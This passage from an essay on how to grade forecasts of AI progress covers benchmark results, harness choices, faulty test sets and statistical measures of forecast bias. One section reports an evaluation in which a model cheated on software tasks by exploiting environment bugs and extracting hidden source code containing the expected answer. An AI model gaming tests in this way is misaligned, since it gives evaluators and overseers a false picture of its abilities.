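| MATH | 50.3% | 64.1% | 73% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 67.5% | 72.5% | 82% | 86.4% |

Steinhardt's forecast was slightly too high for MATH and somewhat too low for MMLU, but both results were well within his range. Hypermind's forecasts were too low for both, and the MMLU result again fell far outside their distribution. The MMLU miss was partly avoidable, because Steinhardt had pointed out at the time that combining the strengths of two existing models would bring the score to 74.2%, which was higher than Hypermind's forecast for the following summer.

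Whether the MMLU result beat the past trend also depends on whether the trend starts from that 74.2% or from 67.5%, the best score of any single model. Steinhardt estimated past progress at about 1.2 points a month. A year at that rate leads to about 82% from the lower score, 4 points below the result, and to about 89% from the higher one, 2 points above it.

Steinhardt's success is encouraging, but it rests on two outcomes, and Metaculus users, whose forecasts he had seen, did slightly better. He also had an advantage over the 2021 contestants, since he had watched them fail and knew about Minerva. The contestants expected MATH scores to rise by about 6 points and they rose by 43, while Steinhardt expected a rise of about 23 and the scores rose by 19. The surprise shrank both because he expected more progress and because progress was slower, but the slower progress isn't evidence of forecasting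 skill.

### Five benchmarks in 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers to forecast five benchmark scores for the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that runs one of the benchmarks, reviewed the results in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The review concludes that the 421 respondents' median benchmark forecasts were mostly right.

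The five scores are hard to compare in points, because a 7-point miss matters more if forecasters expected a rise of 16 points than if they expected 33. Dividing the actual gain by the forecast gain corrects for this. A ratio of 1 means AI improved as much as the median respondent expected, and a ratio of 2 would mean it improved twice as much.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
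|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.78 |
| SWE-bench Verified, updated start | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |

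Cybench was a clear upward surprise. Epoch AI read the respondents' reasons and suspects that many didn't consider the past trend and just judged the tasks to be hard. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores for fear of scrutiny, so they were forecasting what companies would publish more than what models could do. OSWorld's ratio was 1.18 until Epoch AI replaced a reported score of 66.3% with 72.6%.

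SWE-bench Verified has two rows because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, raising the best known score from 55% to 71.7%. The organizers updated the figure shown to respondents several weeks later. The forecast was 7 points too high whichever starting score is used, but AI systems made more than three quarters of the expected gain if it is measured from 55%, and only a little over half if it is measured from 71.7%.

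Neither ratio is quite right, because the 88% pools people who answered before o3 with people who answered after it. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose staff decided how the questions resolved, reports 138 forecasters before o3 and 275 after. A fairer calculation would use each group's own median and starting score.

Pooling forecasts can hide errors in opposite directions, as it did for FrontierMath. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before o3, and about 10% above it among those who answered later. The median for both groups together was 40%, almost exactly the 40.7% that AI systems reached. A different mix of early and late respondents would have made the pooled forecast less accurate.

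Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. For Cybench, 70% of the 130 valid ranges included the actual score of 82%. For SWE-bench Verified, the share that included the result was 87%. By this measure, even the survey's largest benchmark miss was only a moderate surprise. But fewer than half of the respondents gave a range, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

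Half of the survey's respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, much earlier than AI researchers predicted in 2023. A ratio near 1 therefore means that AI progressed about as fast as people who already expected rapid progress had predicted. A more sceptical group would probably have been surprised by how much AI improved on several of the same benchmarks.

The ratio of actual to predicted pace can mislead if the forecaster made more than one prediction, even when the choice of forecaster and starting date is settled. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* uses this ratio to score the group's own scenario of rapid AI progress. On one measure, the ratio is 0.66 or 1.04, depending on which of two predicted paths the grader uses.

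### When the baseline moves

Forecasters learn from new results, so their later forecasts are usually closer. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that by April 2025 the best OSWorld score was about halfway to the respondents' median forecast for December. Anyone asked in April could start from that score and had to predict only eight months ahead instead of twelve.

The interval can be much shorter. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by someone who works at METR, says that forecasts about software engineering made only a month earlier already felt much too conservative. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also raised their forecasts within months, between the first and final stages. In the first stage, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. Steinhardt attributes this to their missing Minerva, perhaps for lack of time.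 A count based on the first stage would therefore record a much larger surprise than one based on the final stage.

A smaller miss doesn't always mean the forecaster has learned anything. Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 20 in January and rises by 5 points a quarter, reaching 40 at the end of the year. A forecaster looks up the score each quarter but always expects it to rise by only 2 points a quarter from then on.

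| Date of forecast | Score on that date | Forecast for the end of the year | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20 | 28 | 12 points |
| April | 25 | 31 | 9 points |
| July | 30 | 34 | 6 points |
| October | 35 | 37 | 3 points |

The forecaster underestimates the pace by the same amount in every row, yet someone who uses the January forecast will report a surprise four times as large as someone who uses October's. The ratio of actual to forecast gain shows that the error is constant, because it is 2.5 in all four rows.

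The counter should therefore choose a fixed lead time before looking at the results, such as twelve months before each deadline, and use each observer's last forecast before then. The same cut-off should apply to trends, which also change as new data arrive. For Opus 4.5, a cut-off at the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet would exclude METR's estimate of a seven-month doubling time, which appeared a few weeks later. The counter would have to fit a trend to the scores available in February 2025, or move the cut-off to the end of March and record that the lead time was eight months instead of nine.

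## Deciding what was achieved, and when

To grade a forecast, someone has to decide what AI achieved and when. The grader has to choose which event counts as the achievement, what setup the system may use, and how to treat cheating and faulty test questions. Any of these choices can turn an upward surprise into a downward one, even though the forecast and the AI system stay the same.

### Four dates for one capability

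A capability becomes feasible when a well-funded laboratory could use known methods to build a system that has it. Later, a laboratory trains a model that has it, perhaps without noticing. Someone then elicits the capability, which means finding a prompt, tool or setting that gets the model to do the task. Finally, someone publishes the result.

A task becomes feasible no later than the date a result showing it is published, so the later the date a grader uses, the slower AI progress seems. Researchers in the AI Impacts surveys forecast when tasks would be feasible, whereas most benchmark questions depend on published scores. Grading a feasibility forecast by the publication date therefore adds downward surprises that don't reflect the forecaster's judgement.

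OpenAI documented a case in which its model GPT-5.6 Sol already had an ability that the official test harness failed to elicit. The test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with people. With the official harness, the model scored 13.3% on the public games.

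OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the model's low score to how the test harness handled memory. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI turned on one setting that keeps the reasoning and another that summarizes old material instead of deleting it. The same model then scored 38.3% while producing about a sixth as much output.

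OpenAI wanted a higher score and ran this test itself, on games that anyone can play online. But it uses the same settings in its own products, and it didn't retrain the model.

The finished model existed by June 26, 2026, when METR (2026) published an evaluation of it, and OpenAI published the higher score on July 29. Suppose a forecaster's median date for an OpenAI model to pass 30% on the public games was July 15. The result is an upward surprise if we date it by when the model had the ability, at least 19 days before the median, but a downward surprise if we date it by when the score was published, 14 days after.

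The ability may have existed even before June 26. An older model, GPT-5.5, scored only 0.4% on the benchmark, but OpenAI's article gives no score for it with the new settings. Failure to elicit an ability is weak evidence that a model lacks it, so we usually know only the latest possible date when a model first had the ability.

Grading errors can also delay the publication of a capability that someone has already elicited. According to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI found an error in January 2026 in its grading of one problem in the hardest tier of its mathematics benchmark. It regraded old answers and found that GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem. One problem was worth about two percentage points, and any forecasting question that closed before the correction used scores that were too low.

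### Two harnesses on one day

In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organization behind ARC-AGI-3, published two sets of scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other, both on a set of games that ARC Prize keeps private.

The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and between moves a model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use the memory features its developer built. For Astra, this harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarizes long histories, much as OpenAI had done for GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

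| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different effort settings, so they don't isolate the effect of the harness. At equal effort, the gap between harnesses ranges from 36 points at the maximum setting to about 80 at the low one. Higher spending doesn't explain the gap, since the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 and the one that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000.

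A forecast of 80% for the best score would have been 17 points too high if Astra were tested with the Standard harness and 20 points too low with the other. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* uses the higher score and claims that the model "saturates" the benchmark. ARC Prize uses the Standard score for comparisons across companies because every model faces the same conditions, but it will report both scores from now on.

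Comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates how fast AI improved. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that news reports, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. That comparison shows a rise of 92 points. With the Standard harness for both models, the rise is 55 points, which is still very large.

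The right harness depends on what the forecast was about. A forecaster who extrapolated from earlier official scores was predicting the next official score, so that forecast should be judged against 62.7%. If the question was whether any AI system could play these games well by September 2026, a high score with the Provider Adapter shows that one could, even if scores with other harnesses were lower. That score counts only if the question allows the tools the system used. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a setup where it could write and run its own code, but warns that those results aren't comparable with its tests on people, who had no such tools.

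Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even on games the systems could solve. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human tester on 96% of levels. This looks like an upward surprise, but ARC Prize described its expectation after seeing the result, so anyone counting surprises would need to find the original statement.

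### Three ways to score cheating

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks than by any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon under three rules. The last column compares each result with an invented forecast of 40 hours.

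| How the grader treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Forecast of 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Too high, by a factor of 3.5 |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Too low, by a factor of 1.8 |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported | Too low, by a factor of more than 6.7 |

The same test runs can therefore make the forecaster look too optimistic or too pessimistic about AI. The longest horizon is at least 24 times the shortest. At the 131-day doubling time METR published in January 2026, horizons would take about 20 months to grow that much.

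Each rule has a weakness. Scoring cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, so 11.3 hours may be too low. Scoring it as success credits the model with programming work it didn't do. Leaving out the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a horizon of this length, which is why the upper limit is 11,400 hours.

METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure. If the forecast was about the figure METR would publish under that rule, it was too high. If it was about what the model could do, "unclear" is a better grade, because METR considers none of the three figures robust, and 40 hours lies at the edge of the first interval and well inside the second. METR believes, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that the model isn't far ahead of its rivals on software and research tasks, which is a reason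 to doubt the 270-hour figure.

METR believes that the prompts in a harness and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. The same model might therefore get a different horizon with another harness or wording, even if both evaluations score cheating as failure.

### Forecasts resolved on faulty tests

Sometimes a benchmark is flawed, and nobody finds the flaw until after the forecasts have resolved. SWE-bench Verified gives models bug reports from open-source projects and checks their repairs with automated tests. Two forecasts for 2025 scores on this benchmark were too high. AI Digest's respondents forecast 88%, but the best score was 80.9%. The AI 2027 scenario forecast 85% by the middle of the year, which AI Futures Project graded against an actual 74.5%, calling progress "surprisingly slow".

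OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which OpenAI chose because its model o3 didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, mostly tests that reject correct fixes. One test requires a function with a particular name that the task description never mentions.

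That is about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and both forecasts would have been impossible to meet. The year's best score would then be about 97% of that maximum, and the shortfall against the forecasts would be due more to faults in the test than to limits in AI capability.

But models did pass some faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce the original repair or exact wording from some tasks, so they had seen those tasks in training. Epoch AI found that at least one model solved 87% of the tasks in its own runs, and it doubted that faulty tasks had kept scores near 80%. But it relied on an estimated error rate of 5%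 to 10%, and OpenAI's audit found a higher rate.

The automated tests can also be too lenient. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed repairs that had passed the tests and would have rejected many of them. Leaked solutions and lenient tests raise the score, while overly strict tests lower it, and nobody has measured the net effect on the 80.9%. The two forecasts were too high for the published score, but it is unclear whether they overestimated the underlying ability.

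FrontierMath had more errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid. By June, it had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

Scores then rose sharply. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on a consulting firm's blog, reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the old version of the hardest tier and 72.5% on the new one. It also relays Epoch AI's finding that the ranking of models stayed similar. Digital Applied attributes most of the rise to the corrections. They could explain nearly all of it only in an extreme case. A score of 35% on the old private set of 48 problems means the model solved 17. Even if it kept all 17 and also solved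 all twelve corrected problems, it would have solved 29 of the 41 that remained, or 71%. Different settings or luck probably contributed too.

The Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* drew 293 forecasters and resolved "no" on the old set. The page lists a probable error rate of 10% as one factor, which would still have allowed a score of 90%. If a third of the problems were unanswerable, the highest possible score was about 67%, so no AI could have reached 85%. The answer might have been "no" even on a sound test, because the best result mentioned on the page is 49%, or about 73% of the answerable problems under that assumption.

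AI Digest's respondents had forecast that AI systems would score 40% on FrontierMath, and the systems scored 40.7%. With a third of the problems unanswerable, 40.7% of the whole set would be about 61% of the answerable ones. It would be unfair to count the 21-point difference as an upward surprise, because the scores that respondents started from came from the same faulty set. If respondents had seen higher scores, they would probably have forecast more than 40%.

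If a forecast predicted a score on a particular test, anyone counting surprises should leave its resolution unchanged, even if the test has known faults. If the count is about capability, they should add a second grade and mark it "unclear" when those faults could change whether the result was above or below the forecast.

Faults in a benchmark may not always hide ability. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, yet the best models pass 80.3% of all its tasks. If the estimate is right, at least 10 points of that score must come from broken tasks.

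### When versions do not share a scale

Converting an old forecast to a new version of a benchmark could avoid these problems, but only if we know how scores on the two versions relate. In the single-author preprint *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) checked this as part of an audit of 62 AI systems, with evidence up to August 12, 2026.

Seven of the systems had time horizons from both METR's old set of tasks and its new one. Costa found that a line fitted to the logarithms of the two horizons had a slope of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A slope of 1 would mean that the new set multiplied every horizon by the same factor. With a slope of 1.206, each doubling on the old tasks corresponds to growth by a factor of about 2.3 on the new ones. If a forecaster expected four doublings on the old tasks, or 16 times the starting horizon, the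 horizon on the new tasks would have to grow to about 28 times its starting value for the forecast to be correct.

The conversion is rough because it uses only seven systems and Costa's method treats the old scores as if they had no measurement error. Costa estimates that it would take about 31 systems to detect a slope that differs from 1 by 10%.

The answer can also depend on the scale used to compare scores. Costa compared six systems tested on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with different questions and answer options. In percentage points, the slope of MMLU-Pro scores against MMLU scores was 1.312, so a 10-point gain on MMLU corresponded to about 13 points on MMLU-Pro. On a logit scale, which uses the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, the slope was 0.976, so the two tests seem to differ by little more than a constant amount. Costa doesn't treat either scale as uniquely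 correct.

Costa also found that 52 of the 71 audited measurements (73%) came from METR's time-horizon work. That share reflects which systems and results Costa selected, so it doesn't describe AI testing as a whole. But the 52 results share tasks, graders and methods of calculation, and an error in any of these could move many of them in the same direction. For example, if METR had always scored cheating as success, every model that cheated would have got the same or a longer horizon. Ten upward surprises in METR's data are therefore not ten independent pieces of evidence, and a counter who finds them should check whether another organization's tests also show upward surprises.

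### Rules to fix beforehand

Most of these disputes would be easier to settle if the person asking the question had chosen the grading rules before anyone knew the result. The table shows such rules applied to an invented question about whether an AI will score at least 80% on ARC-AGI-3 by December 31, 2026.

| What to fix | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Task version | The non-public games in use when the question opens; a corrected set gets a separate grade |
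| Harness | ARC Prize's Standard harness, with the Provider Adapter score reported beside it |
| Budget | At most $50,000 for a complete run |
| Cheating | A game won by exploiting a software fault counts as lost |
| Cut-off date | Score published by December 31; corrections to it accepted until January 31 |
| "Unclear" grade | Used if a known fault or a disputed case of cheating could change the answer |
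| Graders | At least two, who grade separately before comparing notes |

The rule on versions should also cover what happens if someone finds errors in the benchmark. On the prediction site Manifold, the question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* counts only the original benchmark, even if Epoch AI adds problems later. This keeps the test from changing halfway through, but it also ties the answer to the faulty problems. A benchmark's name also doesn't specify which tasks were run. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* mentions that Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks and that OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5.

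If the rules don't name a harness, the person resolving the question may have to choose one after seeing the scores. In November 2025, Bayesian, a Manifold user with a question about the best AI systems, still hadn't decided whether to use Epoch AI's own tests, which had a weaker setup, or the highest score anyone reported. Epoch AI also changes its setup. In November 2025 it gave models ten times as many tokens, the units of text they read and write, for FrontierMath, and in February 2026 it upgraded its SWE-bench Verified harness, which raised scores significantly. A question that names an organization but no settings can therefore get a different answer even if the models stay the same.

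The "unclear" grade lets graders avoid answering yes or no when the evidence supports neither. The organizers of AI Digest's survey did something similar with a question about whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion, which they left without an answer because OpenAI dropped the category during the year. Anyone counting surprises should report how many items are unclear, and what the balance of surprises would be if those items all went one way or all the other. Otherwise a grader could remove inconvenient results by marking them "unclear".

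Careful graders can disagree even when they look at the same tasks. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, marked 200 of the 731 tasks as broken. Another review, with five software engineers per task, marked 249. With only one grader, readers can't see such disagreements. If two graders still disagree after comparing their reasons, whoever is counting can ask a third or record the item as unclear, but should publish both original grades.

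## Measuring the direction and size of a miss

Once a grade is final, the counter can measure how far the forecast missed the outcome and in which direction. The simplest measures are years for dates and points for scores, but they ignore how sure the forecaster was. A 10-point miss is ordinary for someone who expected a score anywhere between 40 and 90, but a serious error for someone who expected 60 to 65.

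### Five measures

Suppose that at the start of 2024, a forecaster gives a 10% chance that the best score on a benchmark at the end of 2025 will be below 50, a 50% chance that it will be below 60 and a 90% chance that it will be below 80. Her median date for a score of 75 is the end of 2027. The best score reaches 75 at the end of 2025.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Years early | Median date − actual date | 2027 − 2025 = 2 years |
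| Points above the median | Actual score − median score | 75 − 60 = 15 points |
| Outcome percentile | Share of the probability below the result | 50% + ¾ × 40% = 80% |
| Tail probability | Share of the probability at the result or beyond it | 100% − 80% = 20% |
| Surprisal | −log₂ of the probability | −log₂ 0.20 = 2.3 bits |

Milestones have no score, so years are a suitable unit for measuring a miss. But a two-year miss is large if the forecaster expected to wait four years and small if she expected to wait forty. Dividing the miss by the expected wait corrects for this, giving one half in the first case and one twentieth in the second.

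Percentage points are easy to read, but the same gain means different things at different parts of the scale. A rise in accuracy from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of a system's errors, while a rise from 90% to 95% removes half of them.

The outcome percentile is the share of a forecaster's probability that lay below the actual result. The 80% in the table is an estimate, because the forecaster gave only three points of her distribution. She placed 50% of her probability below 60 and 40% between 60 and 80. The actual score of 75 is three quarters of the way from 60 to 80, so the estimate adds three quarters of that 40% to the 50%. A percentile above 50 is an upward surprise if higher numbers mean more capable AI. The scale has to be reversed for dates, so a milestone that arrives early, at the 20th percentile of the forecast dates, counts as 80.

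Expressing each outcome as a percentile of its forecast puts scores and dates on one scale, so someone counting surprises can combine them. If the forecasts are sound, about a tenth of the outcomes will fall in each tenth of the scale. Too many outcomes above 50 mean that the forecasters underestimated AI. Too many near both 0 and 100 mean that their ranges were too narrow, so they were overconfident but did not consistently overestimate or underestimate AI.

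The tail probability is the chance the forecaster gave to a result at least as extreme as the actual one. The 20% in the example covers only high results. Someone counting surprises who would have been equally interested in a result far below the median should double the 20% to 40%.

Surprisal converts a probability into bits. One bit is the surprise of getting heads from a fair coin, and each further bit halves the probability. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave Olympiad gold by 2025 a 2.3% chance, which is 5.4 bits, and domain experts gave it 8.6%, which is 3.5 bits. The result was about as surprising to the superforecasters as five or six heads in a row, and to the experts as three or four. The surprisals of unrelated events add up, so someone counting surprises can total them over a list.

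The surprisal of an exact score depends on how finely one divides the scale. Suppose a forecaster spreads her probability evenly over scores from 60 to 80, and the result is 72.3.

| Bin that contains the result | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| 70 to 80 | 50% | 1 bit |
| 72 to 73 | 5% | 4.3 bits |
| 72.3 to 72.4 | 0.5% | 7.6 bits |

The forecast and the result are the same in every row. A report that a forecaster gave "only a 0.5% chance" to a result should therefore state the bin width. For scores, it is usually safer to start from the tail probability, as in the first table. Even with sound forecasts, the surprisal of "this high or higher" averages about 1.4 bits, so 2.3 bits is unremarkable.

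### Accuracy without direction

Forecasting sites usually publish Brier scores or log scores. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which is surprisal with the sign reversed, so higher is better.

Neither the Brier score nor surprisal shows whether a forecaster expects too much or too little of AI. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance that an AI will pass an exam, and it passes. Another gives an 80% chance that an AI will pass a different exam, and it fails. Both forecasts have a Brier score of 0.64 and a surprisal of 2.3 bits, although the first underestimated AI and the second overestimated it.

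The sign of the error, o − p, shows the direction of the miss. The error is +0.8 for the first forecaster and −0.8 for the second, and its average over many questions measures how far the forecasts lean in one direction. The researchers' answers implied that about nine of Levermore's 32 milestones would be achieved, and he counted ten, so the average error is only about +0.03.

The survey of forecasts for 2025 may include an example of two groups whose forecasts leaned different ways but were equally accurate. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. According to AI Futures Project, the two groups performed about equally well. Their accuracy scores alone would not show which group had expected more of AI.

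### When biases cancel out

Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved unambiguously. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) calculated the percentile of each outcome within the platform's combined forecast when the question closed. For benchmarks that measure error, where lower numbers are better, it reversed the scale so that a high percentile always meant faster progress than forecast.

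Across all the questions, he found no evidence of bias using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the distribution of the percentiles and a perfectly even spread. The test isn't very sensitive with so few questions. With 69 results, the gap has to exceed about 16 percentage points to be significant at the usual 5% level. If 65% of the results had been above the forecast medians, the gap at the median would have been 15 points, which isn't enough.

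The picture changed when he separated the questions by subject:

| Category | Example | Forecasts compared with results |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a machine learning test | Progress underestimated |
| Computing power | Performance of graphics chips per dollar | Progress overestimated |
| Publications | Number of new papers in a subfield | Progress overestimated |
| Economic indicators | Market value of technology companies | Slightly overestimated, but consistent with no bias |

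The difference between benchmarks and the other categories was probably not due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the average benchmark percentile didn't overlap with the intervals for computing power or publications, and it overlapped with the economic interval by only two percentage points. A regression comparing each category with benchmarks gave p-values below 0.01 for all three differences.

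Pooling different kinds of questions can hide opposite biases. If 20 benchmark questions have an average percentile of 70 and 20 publication questions have an average of 30, the overall average is 50. With 30 benchmark questions and 10 publication questions, it would be 60 without any change in how people forecast. The pooled result therefore depends partly on which questions the organizers chose, and a correction based on it would leave both sets of forecasts wrong.

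Prieto doubts that all of the categories other than tests measure AI progress, which weakens the interpretation that AI improves surprisingly fast on tests while its effects on the world lag behind. Some of the computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest don't contain graphics chips. The number of papers posted over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. The largest misses about computing power came from jumps in chip prices, which probably reflected pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners.

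The benchmark questions are the relevant ones for counting capability surprises, and their results tended to be higher than forecast. But most of the forecasts came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, nobody had thoroughly checked the analysis, and 42 questions had yet to resolve or had no clear answer. Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress up to then, and he expected forecasters to learn from it.

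The forecasts had problems besides the lean. When they were too optimistic about progress, the result was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. With sound forecasts, results would fall between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th. The crowd therefore left too little room for slow progress on some questions, even though it underestimated benchmarks on average. The largest misses in both directions included questions about computing power, economic indicators, and text and image benchmarks. Prieto saw no common cause and didn't think they were near misses caused by a paper published just before the deadline.

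The crowd was only a little more accurate than a flat forecast, which spreads probability evenly over the allowed range. Its average log score was 0.70 bits, compared with zero for the flat forecast and 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. A score of 0.70 means that the crowd typically put about 1.6 times as much probability near the result as the flat forecast did. About 70% of the crowd's forecasts beat the flat one, which isn't necessarily a poor result. Even a perfect forecast for the sum of two dice beats a flat one only two times in three, because the dice sometimes produce an unlikely total.

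The comparison with 2.17 may also be unfair, since many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for the site. Within the tournament, though, a longer gap between closing and resolution didn't lower the scores, and questions with more forecasters didn't score better. Each question had between 25 and 100 forecasters, which may be enough that adding more makes little difference.

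Later forecasts show a different pattern. According to AI Futures Project, the median respondent in the 2025 survey was about right on benchmarks but predicted only about half of AI companies' actual revenue. Planned Obsolescence's writer was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, and noted that this was the reverse of the conventional wisdom. These are different forecasters, so the change may not be due to learning, but it is still a reason to measure the bias again for each period and group instead of relying on the tournament's result.

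### How little a short tally proves

The easiest way to look for a lean is to count how many results came in above the forecast median. Suppose nine out of twelve did. If the forecasts have no bias, each result is as likely to be above the median as below it, so the tally behaves like twelve tosses of a fair coin. Of the 4,096 possible sequences of tosses, 299 contain nine or more heads:

P(9 or more of 12) = (220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 = 7.3%

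If upward and downward surprises were equally likely, nine or more upward surprises in twelve would happen about one time in fourteen (7.3%). That figure applies only if the counter was looking for underestimates from the start. A counter who would also have reported nine downward surprises should double it to 14.6%. Neither number is the probability that the forecasters are unbiased, which also depends on what one knew about them before the tally.

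A short tally can also miss a large bias. With twelve questions, the counter needs ten upward surprises to bring the probability under no bias below 5%. Even if three quarters of all results land above the forecasters' medians, a set of twelve will contain ten or more such results only 39% of the time. The same proportion is stronger evidence in a longer list. With 18 upward surprises in 24 questions, the probability under no bias falls to 1.1%.

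These calculations treat the questions as unrelated, but AI questions often are related. A new language model can raise scores in mathematics, programming and reading on the same day. Suppose one release settled four of the nine upward surprises, and those four are counted as one. The tally becomes six upward surprises out of nine, and the chance of six or more is 25% if there is no bias.

Treating the four results as one event may be too strict, since a model can do better than expected in programming and worse in reading. If every pair of results has correlation r, n questions are equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Twelve questions with a correlation of 0.3 are therefore equivalent to about 2.8. The correlation is hard to estimate from a short list, so it is probably more useful to name the release behind each result and report two tallies, one counting every result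 separately and one counting results from the same release as one event.

A tally also ignores how large the surprises were. Two sets of twelve results can have the same tally, nine above the forecast median and three below, but very different average percentiles. If the nine are at the 60th percentile and the three at the 5th, the average is about 46, slightly below the midpoint of 50. If the nine are at the 90th and the three at the 40th, the average is 77.5. With sound, unrelated forecasts, the average of twelve percentiles has a standard error of about 8 points, so 46 is unremarkable and 77.5 is strong evidence of underestimation.

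### Grading AI 2027 by its pace

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario with dated predictions about AI progress up to the end of 2027. It describes a single path without a probability for each step, so there is no distribution from which to calculate a percentile. The AI Futures Project instead grades the scenario by pace, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast.

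For a single prediction, the simplest measure is the ratio used earlier for benchmarks, the actual gain divided by the predicted gain. If a quantity grows by doubling, it makes more sense to count doublings. Suppose a time horizon grows from one hour to eight in a year in a scenario, but the actual horizon goes from one hour to four. That is two of the three predicted doublings, a pace of 67%. Counting hours instead would give a gain of three hours out of a predicted seven, or 43%.

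For the 2025 predictions as a whole, the authors' headline figure is about 65%. How they combined the predictions affects that number considerably:

| How the predictions are combined | Pace compared with AI 2027 |
|---|---|
| By category, then across categories | 58% to 66% |
| Mean of the individual predictions | 75% |
| Median of the individual predictions | 84% |

Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The forecasters gave those seven less weight because they consider computing power less central to AI progress than capabilities. That makes sense for a capability count, but their average also includes company revenue and valuations, which such a count would leave out. The two capability measures had very different results. The best score on SWE-bench Verified started at 72% and rose by less than a fifth of the gain predicted for mid-2025.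 METR's 80% time horizon grew almost exactly as fast as predicted. The lower ratio of 0.66 comes from the forecasters' original graph of the predicted path, which contained an error.

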